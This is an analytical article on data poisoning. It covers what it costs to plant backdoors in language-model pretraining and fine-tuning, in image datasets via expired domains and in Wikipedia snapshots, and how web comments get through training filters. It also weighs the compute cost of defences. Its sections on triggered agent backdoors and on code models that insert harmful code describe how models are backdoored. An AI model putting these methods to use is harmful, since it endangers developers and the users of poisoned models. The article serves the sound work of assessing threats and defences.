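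Supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor stronger. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once on 30.2% of prompts after pretraining and on 92% after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which the agent receives requests and gives commands. Clean fine-tuning taught it this format, which let the backdoored model produce the command more often. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning changed the rate by less than two percentage points.

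The poison was hard to notice in ordinary use. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and their average score on general benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the clean models'.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the poisoned documents, and nobody used gradients to adjust their wording. Documents that described the backdoor behaviour gave the 92.7% success rate, while documents that demonstrated it in sample conversations gave 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the descriptions as facts, which later training on conversations doesn't correct. An attacker can therefore make the poison much more effective by changing how it is written, without any of the computation that attacks on image classifiers need.

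The amount of poison is a bigger obstacle for the attacker. A 0.1% share of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, and the team generated 500,000 documents to supply it. At $15 per million tokens, writing them with a language model would cost about $1,500, not counting the prompts. Placing them on websites that a developer will crawl would be harder. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attacker using public comment sections would have to post on 100,000 to 1 million pages even for 250 documents.

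The attack nearly stopped working with less poison. Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned share to 0.0005%, or 2,500 short documents, for the largest model and the rare trigger. These documents contained about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor. After post-training, the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts (about 14 out of 1,000) in a single training run, compared with 20% at the full amount in the matching run. With 20 times as much poison (a share of 0.01%), the rate was 0.8%, which they attribute to chance. They didn't report the ordinary trigger at these low shares, so its 92.7% result may not hold with 2,500 documents.

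A near-constant number of poisoned documents may therefore be enough for a simple backdoor measured straight after pretraining, while a more harmful one that lasts through post-training seems to need hundreds or thousands of times as many. This comparison is imprecise because the behaviours, models and measures of success differ. Hu and colleagues also used only one dataset size, so their experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed would stay constant as the clean data grew.

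Larger models were more vulnerable in every setting they tested, which is worrying because commercial models have far more than 4 billion parameters. But commercial post-training is probably far more extensive too, so a backdoor that survived post-training in these experiments might not survive months of it at a large company. Pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model took 4.5 days on 16 H200 processors, or 1,728 GPU-hours. All three post-training stages together took about 100 GPU-hours, and the reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks.

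### What optimised text adds

Attackers would want to avoid exact optimisation because each metagradient takes as much computation as four or five training runs. At 1,728 GPU-hours per run, one improvement to the poison for this 4-billion-parameter model would take 7,000 to 9,000 GPU-hours. The 13-billion-parameter model from 2025, trained on 260 billion tokens, needed almost nine times as much arithmetic as the smaller model, so even a single test run at that size would take about 15,000 GPU-hours on the same processors.

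Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, instead adapted gradient matching, the method that had made targeted attacks on ImageNet practical. They wanted a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appeared in its training data. To achieve this, the gradient of the poisoned text has to point in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the secret prompt and response. They intended the method as a defence for dataset owners, who could add the poison before publishing their data, then check whether somebody else had trained a model on it without permission.

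Optimising poisoned text is harder than optimising poisoned images because an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel's brightness. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, there are about 10¹²⁰¹ possible sequences of 256 tokens, far too many to search. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore replaced each token with a list of probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities can change gradually, so the usual gradient methods work on them. After 200 rounds of adjustment, the team drew actual tokens from the probabilities.

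They tested the poison on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poisoned. For the largest model, the chance that a model trained without the poison would match the secret responses equally well was about 10⁻⁵⁵. This is overwhelming evidence that the model learned the secrets, but it isn't an attack success rate. A response token counted as correct if it was among the model's most likely predictions, even if the model would usually have chosen a different one.

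The optimisation hides the poison's purpose. A developer who searches the training data for the secret response won't find it, and a filter that stops the model from repeating its training data won't block it. But in the team's comparison, the optimised poison was less effective than simply inserting the secret prompt and response into the data. The optimised text was also a jumble of unrelated words, and an off-the-shelf classifier that rates the quality of web text marked every piece of it as low quality. Many developers already run such a filter, and they would discard the poison without suspecting an attack. Optimised text can therefore be easier to remove than the plain descriptions that Hu and colleagues used, which read like ordinary technical writing.

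The experiments took 2,000 GPU-hours on A100 processors. That covers every model the team trained, including the victims, so one attack would take less. One training run took 8 GPU-hours for the smallest model, 32 for the middle one and 128 for the largest. Before the search can begin, the attacker also needs a clean model trained similarly to the victim's. The team trained the larger clean models on 20 billion tokens, twice as many as the largest victim, which suggests that a clean 1.4-billion-parameter model took about 256 GPU-hours. They did not report the search time separately.

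To attack a commercial model, an outsider would have to guess its architecture and training settings, and a surrogate of the same size would take as much computation to train as the victim. However, the surrogate can be a different size. Poison made on the 1.4-billion-parameter model worked better against the smallest model than poison made on a model of that same size. Poison made on a small surrogate also worked against a larger victim, which is the more practical approach for an attacker, but the experiments covered only a tenfold range of sizes. All the models used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and the poison may not work on a model with a different one.

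Optimisation makes more sense in fine-tuning, where test runs are short and the attacker may be able to place only a few examples. Muhamed and colleagues used computation in this setting to choose which examples to insert.

### Ten examples and $100

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, fine-tuned a backdoor into an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Digital Trends, citing The Register, reports that ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably write code that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The attack took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise. The article doesn't name the model or the hardware, so the hour can't be compared with the timings above.

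*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports a similar result. A researcher at AISLE, another security company, fine-tuned a backdoor into five open-weight models with different architectures. The models inserted harmful code every time they edited one particular software project and behaved normally on all the other tasks tested.

The figures of ten examples and 250 documents measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which attack is smaller. An attacker who runs the fine-tuning chooses all of the data, their order and the number of passes. They can test the result and try again the same afternoon. They could just as easily use 10,000 examples, since nobody else has to accept them. An attacker who publishes web pages controls none of this. The attack works only if a crawler collects the pages, the pages pass the developer's filters, and the backdoor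 survives months of training on data the attacker has never seen.

An attacker who controls the fine-tuning still has to get people to use the altered model. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that hostile fine-tuning produces a new file with a new hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Anyone who downloads the original release and checks the hash is unaffected. The attacker must either persuade somebody to choose the altered version, perhaps by offering it as an improved model for a particular task, or break into the account that distributes the original.

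That is plausible, since many of the people Grosse and colleagues surveyed already fine-tuned third-party models. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post by Microsoft's security researchers, treats poisoned models and poisoned fine-tuning datasets as threats to the software supply chain. An attacker who supplies only a poisoned dataset again has no control over the training, and has to rely on somebody else to fine-tune on the data. They could publish the dataset for others to download or, as Souly and colleagues suggest, get hired as one of the contractors who write examples for a developer. The practical feasibility of these approaches has been studied less than the poisoning of web pages.

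## What does it cost to place poison in real training data?

In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of a large public image collection for about $60 a year. Poisoned text for a language model costs almost nothing to post online, but developers' filters discard most of it before training. In a 2026 simulation, only about 4% of the comments that researchers inserted into web pages survived. Neither attack needs much computing power, so the years of work on faster optimisation are little help in judging who could carry one out.

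### Buying part of an image dataset

Most earlier work assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider could do this and found two weaknesses in how people collect and share web data.

The $60 attack affects image datasets. Many of these are only lists of web addresses with captions, because publishing the images would take too much storage or raise privacy and copyright problems. Each user of the dataset has to download the images from those addresses, sometimes years after it was made. Owners regularly stop paying for their domains in the meantime, and anyone who then buys one can serve a different image from the one the maintainers saw.

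The other weakness affects datasets that copy a site anyone can edit. Wikipedia publishes full snapshots on a regular schedule, and developers train on them. Volunteers undo much vandalism within minutes, but an edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot permanently.

Carlini and colleagues priced the expired domains in July 2023. For LAION-400M, $60 a year would have bought control of about 41,000 images, or 0.15 cents per image, and $1,000 a year would have bought control of at least 200,000. Older datasets have a larger share of their images on expired domains. The share was about 6.5% for PubFig, a collection of faces from 2010, compared with 0.7% for LAION-400M, which dates from 2021. Even a new dataset can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release in August 2022 an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its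 images for under $1,000.

Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. To count these downloads, the team bought six domains from each of the ten datasets they studied, returned an error message instead of images, and logged the requests. They counted at least ten downloads of LAION-400M a month and 29 of CC-3M, a much smaller dataset from 2018. Over six months, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

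The new owner of a domain can change the images but not their captions, so the team tested whether changing images was enough. They searched domains costing up to $1,000 in total for captions that suited the attack, replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, and trained an image-text matching model for 32 epochs on 16 A100 processors. The attack changed the model's label for the chosen image 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a chosen image as unsafe, worked more than 90% of the time. The 1,000 images were 0.00025% of the dataset, a fortieth of what $60 could buy. Images with useful captions are scarce, so an attacker with a particular goal may have to pay more than the lowest price per image suggests.

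The team also looked for signs that someone had already done this. In CC-3M, one domain had changed both its owner and its pictures, but the new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious. This is reasonable evidence against a large, crude attack but weaker evidence against a careful one, because the check looked for visible changes and 183 million images had changed since the dataset's release, presumably nearly all for ordinary reasons.

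### What the fixes cost

Maintainers can protect a list of images by publishing a hash of each one. The download program then discards any file whose hash doesn't match. Computing hashes takes little work, but the check also discards images that have changed harmlessly, for example because a website compressed them. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the images still online. Fingerprints that tolerate small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match.

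The May 2024 revision of Carlini and colleagues' paper reports that six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, had published hashes. The team had also added an optional hash check to the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. Anyone who turns on the check and uses those hashes is safe from the $60 attack. But people may not bother to publish or check hashes. Two of the older face datasets already had hashes, yet nearly all the tools for downloading those datasets did not check them. Three large datasets released after the team's first warning had no hashes.

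For Wikipedia, the team estimated that a well-timed attacker could get changes into 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that account bans and limits on editing speed would probably prevent an attack of that size. Of the other languages they studied, 63% were easier to poison than English, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%.

Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would make the timing of each copy much harder to guess. Moderators take 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, so this would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles from a single bad edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply its moderators' corrections before release, which would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither change needs much computation. Snapshots would come out later, though, and Wikipedia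 would still depend on volunteers, who may not notice a subtle edit. Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

These fixes don't work for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text used to train language models. Its pages change all the time for legitimate reasons, and it has no trusted original to compare them with and no moderators to check them.

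### Getting text through the filters

Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models, while 97% come from Common Crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July 2026, therefore studies ordinary websites where strangers can leave comments. The researchers replaced the comments in saved copies of real pages with their own text, without posting anything on live sites, then processed the pages with the public tools used to build Dolma 3.

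Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The program that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the inserted comments. Three sets of filters then removed most of the pages: simple rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8%, a language check kept 40.4% of the rest, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained, which leaves 5.5%. The chance that text aimed at a random page reaches the training data is therefore

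0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which was enough for a simple gibberish backdoor. The real number is probably lower, because an attacker would skip pages without a comment section. On pages that have one, about 4% of comments survive, so placing 250 would take roughly 6,300 successful posts. But in a larger count, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and some sites may block automated posts in ways the researchers couldn't detect.

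A comment is also much shorter than the documents in the gibberish experiment. The inserted text averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens per document. So 250 comments contain about 3% as much poison as 250 of those documents, and nobody has shown that this is enough. To reach 0.13% of Common Crawl, which is more text than all of Wikipedia, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows it.

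Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of poison far more often than others. After GPT-4o-mini rewrote the poisoned pages, a claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of them, an artificial trigger string in 6.7%, and the random characters of a gibberish attack in 1.2%. Rewriting in a real pipeline may therefore be especially likely to remove the backdoor that is easiest to plant in an experiment.

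The researchers used more computation by having GPT-4.1 revise its comments over several rounds, with the filters' results as feedback, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. They also tested whether an attacker could pay to place text through online advertising. They found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, because most crawlers save a page before its advertisements load.

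### What the surviving text does

The same study measured the effect of such comments on models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The poison praised one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned each model on clean instructions. Before and after fine-tuning, they checked which of two matching statements, one favouring each company, the model assigned a higher probability. Unpoisoned models favoured the company the poison praised 51–57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate before and after fine-tuning.

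| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens poisoned | 0.01% poisoned | 0.1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 |

With 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The drop is less steep at the lower poison rates, where the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 18–21%. These percentages are imprecise because each score comes from only 20 test comparisons for each of three company pairs, and the remaining effects in the largest models are one to three points.

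Before fine-tuning, the amount of poison seems to have mattered more than its share of the training data. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so 0.01% of the smallest model's data and 0.001% of the 709-million-parameter model's data both come to roughly 270,000 poisoned tokens. The effects were similar, at 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the second dataset was 11 times as large. This fits the earlier finding that backdoors need a near-constant number of poisoned documents. The comparison is rough because model size changed too.

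Poison totalling 270,000 tokens is about 5,400 comments in the final dataset, which would require some 140,000 successful posts if 4% survive. That much poison would have moved a fine-tuned 709-million-parameter model by about 1.5 points. All the poison behind the table's figures used labels such as "User" and "Assistant", which a filter could easily find. In a separate test with 0.1% poison, examples without labels worked almost as well as labelled ones before fine-tuning, but the largest model showed no measurable preference afterwards.

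These results seem to conflict with those of Hu and colleagues, whose agent backdoor grew stronger with fine-tuning and model size. Both studies used 0.1% poison, and their model sizes overlap. The difference may come from the kind of behaviour each attack implanted. Fine-tuning taught the command format that the backdoor needed, but learning to follow instructions does not strengthen a slight preference for one aircraft maker. That preference also has no trigger to keep it separate from everything else the model learns. Neither study tested this explanation.

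### Are the assumed attackers realistic?

Sceptics have argued for years that poisoning research assumes attackers have more access than they would in practice. Cinà and colleagues find it unsurprising that an attacker who controls almost the whole dataset can lower a model's overall accuracy. They accept such studies as worst-case tests, but want researchers to limit what the attacker knows and controls, and to test attacks on real applications where defenders respond.

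*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) argues that poison is hard to place at each stage of a language model's development. Developers take pretraining text from the web but clean it thoroughly, and they supervise the people or models that write the instruction and preference data. Customers who fine-tune a model usually collect a small dataset of their own, which they can check, and companies restrict access to the databases that a model searches. Most of the attacks reviewed in the paper assume that the attacker can change part of the data, and the paper argues that this assumption is poorly justified. An attacker who does poison one stage has no control over later stages, and later training can dilute the poison.

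For pretraining, the objection is weaker than it was. Carlini and colleagues showed how outsiders could reach the data, and the 2026 comment study measured the effect of cleaning, which removed most but not all of the poison. The paper by He and colleagues itself treats web crawling as a realistic way to insert poison. The evidence on dilution is mixed, since a backdoor survived later training but a preference mostly didn't. For instruction and preference data, the objection probably holds until somebody measures how easily an outsider could insert poison.

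Access is also the central issue in federated learning, where many phones or computers train a shared model on their own data and send back only the changes to its parameters. Cinà and colleagues cite *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), a critical evaluation of poisoning attacks on production federated learning, for a similar argument about how much an attacker can control. A researcher simulating 100 devices in a laboratory can control 1% of them by changing one line of code, but an attacker would have to take over a million phones to control the same share of a service with 100 million.

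Researchers still disagree about this setting. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences for federated learning, cites both *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* and a paper whose title includes the reply "Yes, You Really Can". The second paper concerns unusual inputs, in the "tails" of the data. Few honest devices have such inputs, so there is less clean data to counteract the poison, much as ordinary web text does little to counteract a rare trigger.

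### Attempts outside the laboratory

People are now openly trying to poison commercial AI systems. Nightshade, the best-known tool for artists, subtly alters images to try to disrupt models trained on them. In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data where AI companies' crawlers will find them. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the data consist of code with logic errors and other bugs, and cites an unnamed source who says the group's members work for major US AI companies. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that the wider movement to poison AI carries a huge risk of collateral damage.

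Neither project appears to have publicly shown damage to a commercial model. Landymore notes that it isn't clear how many sites will join Poison Fountain or whether companies can filter out its data. Its goal of making models worse in general is also difficult, because that kind of damage depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. Poisoning even 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token dataset would take 10 billion tokens of faulty code. All of this code comes from one project, so a company that learns to recognise it could remove much of it at once.

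The clearest successes have been in web search. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group, created in January, with 46,000 followers. Misinformation groups like it once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Wilkowski's *AI poisoning* (2026) reports that as late as February, Google's AI Overviews described an invented cat that wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. Wilkowski doubts that such tricks amount to resistance against the companies.

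An AI search summary can be wrong even if no one poisoned the model's training data. The search engine finds current web pages and gives them to a language model, which summarises them without changing its parameters. A false post can affect the summary as soon as the search engine finds it, without having to pass training filters or remain effective through months of later training. The effect can also disappear as soon as the post does. Neither the rabies story nor the cat shows that anyone changed a trained model.

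The same uncertainty applies to the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims. Many observers suspect that its operators write more for AI crawlers than for human readers, and chatbots have repeated some of its claims. But a chatbot with web access may have found the articles through a web search while answering. To show that the articles had influenced a model through training, a researcher would have to turn off web search, ask about claims that appeared only on the network's sites, and compare the answers with those of a model trained before the articles existed.

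## How much time do defences add before and during training?

A developer who has collected poisoned data can remove the poison before training or limit its effect during training. The quickest filters take less than a second on a small image dataset. Adversarial training can take around ten times the computation of ordinary training. Retraining the model once for each example, with that example left out, is impractical for almost any real dataset.

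The table shows how the extra computation grows. In it, n is the number of examples, d the number of values (such as pixels) in each example, h the number of features a trained model computes from each example, C the number of classes (assumed equal in size), and R the computation for one ordinary training run.

| Work the defence requires | Extra computation grows with |
|---|---|
| Comparing each example with its class average | n × d |
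| Comparing each example with every other in its class | n² × d / C |
| Training a model and decomposing its features | R + n × h² |
| Retraining without each example in turn | n × R |
| Computing k extra gradients in every training step | k × R |

### Filters that only read the data

The simplest filter averages all the examples in a class and discards those farthest from the average. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tests this filter and four others. One of them, the "slab" filter, measures distance only along the line between the averages of two classes, since differences in other directions matter less for telling the classes apart. Another, a nearest-neighbour filter, discards examples that are far from their five closest neighbours.

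CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images contain about 154 million colour values. A filter that compares each image with ten class averages takes well under a second on an ordinary processor. A filter that compares each image with the other 4,999 in its class has to compare about 770 billion pairs of values, which takes 77 seconds at 10 billion pairs a second. If the dataset were 100 times as large, the first filter would still take only seconds, but the second would take about nine days. Approximate searches can shorten this considerably by skipping most of the comparisons.

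These filters also discard clean data. The defender usually removes a fixed share of each class without knowing how much of it is poisoned. If 1% of the data is poisoned and the filter removes 5%, four out of five discarded examples are clean even if the filter catches all the poison.

### Filters that train a model first

A poisoned image's pixel values can look ordinary. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) cites earlier work in which classical outlier detection failed to separate poisoned images from clean ones. Many defenders therefore train a model on the suspicious data and examine the model's features, which a backdoor must affect to change the model's answer.

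Spectral signatures, a 2018 method, takes the features of every image in a class, subtracts their average and finds the direction in which they vary most. If a trigger gives the poisoned images a strong shared feature, they tend to lie far out along that direction. The defender removes the most extreme images and trains a new model on the rest. Activation clustering, from the same year, compresses the features to a few numbers per image and splits each class into two groups. An unusually small group probably contains the poisoned images.

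With 512 features per image, the decomposition for CIFAR-10 takes about 13 billion operations, or roughly a second on an ordinary processor. More classes mean more matrices, but each has fewer rows, so the total hardly changes. Nearly all the added time comes from training the first model. If the defender trains it as thoroughly as the final one, the whole process takes twice as long as ordinary training.

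A second training run may also achieve very little. Geiping and colleagues tested an outlier filter against their gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10, with 2,000 poisoned images among the 5,000 in one class. Removing 500 images from that class caught 248 poisoned ones, compared with 200 for random removal, and removing 1,000 caught 467, compared with 400. That left more than 1,500 poisoned images, three times as many as the attack needed for a 90% success rate in other experiments. The attack changes the images so slightly that their features are distributed much like those of clean images.

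*SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) reduces the time needed for the first model. It defends text classifiers and other small language models. Its first model is a lightweight "probe" that the defender trains on part of the data and later throws away. For every example with the attacker's target label, SCOUT removes one word at a time and measures how much the probe's score for that label falls. It averages the falls for each word across the dataset, then discards the examples that contain the most influential words. SCOUT can catch triggers that fit naturally into a sentence, such as an ordinary medical term in a clinical note. Filters that look for out-of-place words tend to miss these triggers.

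On two Tesla V100 processors, SCOUT added 18.98–32.33% to the time of one fine-tuning run. The fine-tuning was quick because it changed only a small set of added parameters, for three epochs. Only one of the defences that Afane and colleagues compared took less time.

That overhead is surprisingly low given the number of words the probe has to test. SCOUT's largest set of long texts has 25,000 film reviews, each shortened to about 100 words. If half the reviews have the target label, SCOUT has to run the probe about 1.25 million times. Three epochs of fine-tuning take about as much work as 225,000 such runs on a model of the same size. A full-sized probe would take more than five times as long as the fine-tuning, so the low overhead must depend on a much smaller probe or much faster processing. The defender also has to know which label the attacker wants, or else test the words for every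 class, which roughly doubles the scoring work with two classes and quadruples it with four.

The most influential words aren't necessarily triggers. "Wonderful" strongly affects a film review's score for good reason, and removing every review that contains it would make the classifier worse.

### Repeated retraining

Checking each example by retraining the model without it takes one training run per example. Each run also takes longer on a larger dataset, so doubling the dataset roughly quadruples the total time.

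The defender can estimate how removing each example would change the validation loss V without retraining the model n times, using the same Hessian equation as the bilevel attacks. The defender solves Hv = ∂V/∂θ once, then multiplies v by each example's own gradient. Computing all those gradients takes about as much arithmetic as one epoch of training. As in the bilevel attacks, the estimate can be wrong if training stops short of a minimum.

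Neither version helps much against a targeted attack. Geiping and colleagues found that their targeted attack changed accuracy on clean images by only about 0.1 percentage points. A defender who doesn't know the target has no reason to check the one prediction that the poison changed.

Jin and colleagues retrain on groups of examples. They assume that training on clean images doesn't help a model learn the backdoor, and that training on backdoored images doesn't help it classify clean ones. Their method trains a model on a random part of the data, keeps the examples with the lowest loss, and repeats this with a smaller selection each time until the remaining examples should be either all clean or all poisoned. It sets that group aside and starts again on the rest. Finally, it trains a separate model on each group, and these models vote on which groups are clean, with larger groups given more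 weight.

The added time depends on the number of groups and the number of rounds needed to find each one. If a round takes a quarter as long as ordinary training, finding eight groups with four rounds each would add the equivalent of eight ordinary training runs. The final models add about one more, since together they train on the whole dataset once. Measuring how well every pair of groups fits together would be simpler, but Jin and colleagues avoided this because it requires training on each group several times.

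In return, the method reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in 134 of 165 tests on CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell by about two points. Against the standard backdoor with wrong labels, the method succeeded in 22 of 24 tests, while the best of three earlier defences succeeded in five. The method relies on most of the data being clean, which is a safe assumption for most outside attackers.

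Detectors that come with a proof that they work can take much more computation. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, report that an earlier method with such a proof has to solve an NP-complete problem, and that its average running time was "entirely prohibitive" in practice. Their own test runs in polynomial time. On CIFAR, it missed slightly less poison and raised slightly fewer false alarms than the best existing detector, but it missed slightly more poison on traffic signs. The test is designed for a data source that was clean at some earlier point, so the proof may not apply to a new source.

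### Changing the training itself

At each step of adversarial training, the defender searches for small pixel changes that raise the loss on the current batch, then trains the model on the altered images. A common version takes ten gradient steps to find the changes and one to update the model, so it computes 11 gradients per batch instead of one. The altered images make faint patterns less reliable, which helps against unlearnable examples.

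Zhu and colleagues timed this in 2023 on one RTX 3090 GPU, along with a faster defence they had developed. Their defence runs the adversarial search on a two-layer network, which takes much less computation than searching on the full model. It adds the resulting changes to the images once, then trains the full model with random crops, colour changes and greyscale copies.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | Faster defence |
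|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 270 minutes | about 80 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | about 480 minutes | about 80 minutes |

Adversarial training probably took longer on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 because the team trained for 200 epochs instead of 110, not because CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. The two datasets have the same number of training images, and multiplying the 270 minutes for CIFAR-10 by 200/110 gives 491, close to the 480 measured for CIFAR-100. The team's faster defence seems to have used 200 epochs on both datasets, so on CIFAR-10 adversarial training took about six times as long per epoch as the faster defence, though only three and a half times as long in total.

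The faster defence also gave higher accuracy against five of the eight poisoning methods tested on CIFAR-10. Against NTGA, for example, its accuracy was 89%, compared with 84% for the best version of adversarial training. But against poison made the same way as adversarial examples, it reached only 61%, compared with 85%. A developer who doesn't know which poison is in the data might still choose the slower defence.

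Adversarial training can also use a single search step, which requires two gradients per training step instead of 11. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on five kinds of poison, this change lowered accuracy by two to six points.

The defender also has to guess how large a pixel change the search should allow. When poison changed pixels by up to 8 levels, accuracy stayed below 30% with a search limit of 2 levels, rose to about 77% with a limit of 6, and fell to between 53% and 63% with a limit of 16. These tests didn't use random crops or flips, so the accuracies are lower than in the main comparison. The defender may need another full training run to discover each wrong guess.

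Stronger regularisation takes almost no extra time, but the evidence on whether it helps is conflicting. Cinà and colleagues found it helpful, while Koh and colleagues warn that it can make a model more vulnerable, because a strongly regularised model is less able to fit a small group of poisoned examples separately from the rest. The poison may then distort the model's predictions on other inputs.

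### Limiting the influence of each example

To train with differential privacy, a developer usually computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each of the B examples in a batch and shortens any that is longer than a cap τ. The update then uses

(1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, τ/‖gᵢ‖) + random noise].

A poisoned example can therefore shift the average gradient by at most τ/B, and the noise makes small shifts harder to distinguish from chance.

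This method is slow because it needs separate gradients, whereas ordinary training needs only their sum, which the processor accumulates. For an image classifier with 11 million parameters, the sum takes up 44 megabytes, but 128 separate gradients take up 5.6 gigabytes. Some programs save memory by first computing only the length of each gradient, then running a second backward pass to get the sum of the shortened gradients. A backward pass takes about twice as much work as a forward pass, so adding a second one raises the total from three units to five, an increase of about two-thirds.

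Geiping and colleagues avoided the extra work of capping each example's gradient when they tested the defence against their targeted attack. They capped the gradient of the whole batch instead and relied on noise to weaken the poison. To push the attack success rate below 15% on CIFAR-10, they had to add enough noise to lower accuracy by over 20 percentage points. Their version doesn't provide the full privacy guarantee, and full differential privacy might give a different result.

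Without the defence, their classifier was right about 92% of the time. Few developers would accept a loss of 20 points, or 2,000 more mistakes on 10,000 test images, to protect a single image from an attack that would otherwise have changed almost nothing else. Geiping and colleagues also found that attackers can counter the defence well by adding similar noise while making the poison. This takes hardly any extra computation.

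EPIc, a 2022 defence, removes suspicious examples during training instead of adding noise to every update. At regular intervals, it groups the examples in each class by their gradients and drops any without close neighbours. The method relies on the observation that clean-label attacks often depend on a few poisoned images whose gradients differ sharply from those of their class.

EPIc can add little time to training because it compares images using approximate gradients from the model's last layer, which can be as small as one number per class. Storing complete gradients for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images would take 2.2 terabytes with the same 11-million-parameter classifier. The approximate gradients take only two megabytes (500,000 numbers) and can be computed from the model's ordinary output. Comparing every pair of images within a class then takes a few billion operations. However, the defence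 works only if the last layer contains enough information to reveal the poison.

### Filtering text for a large language model

Pretraining a language model takes so much computation that even a fairly large filter can be a small addition. Running one token through a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. Training on that token takes about six, because the backward pass takes twice as much work as the forward pass. If a filter with P_f parameters reads every training token once, its computation as a share of the cost of training a model with P parameters is

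2P_f / 6P = P_f / 3P.

A filter with 1 billion parameters therefore adds 1/210, or about 0.5%, to the computation needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model. With 20 training tokens per parameter and processors that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, training takes about 408,000 GPU-hours and the filter about 1,900. The proportion is larger for small developers. For the 4-billion-parameter model in the 2026 agent-backdoor experiments, the same filter would add about 8%, or 144 GPU-hours to the original 1,728. These filter times are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the filter uses the processors as efficiently as training does.

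These estimates also count only the text kept for training, but a filter must process the rejected text too. In the 2026 study of poisoned web comments, 5.5% of the extracted pages passed all the standard filters. At that rate, a 1-billion-parameter filter run on every page would process about 18 tokens for each one kept, which would raise its compute from 0.5% to nearly 9% of the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter model. Running the simple rules and the language check first would reduce this to about 1%, because nearly half of the pages that pass them also pass the final quality filter. Both the 9% and 1% figures assume that pages are equally long.

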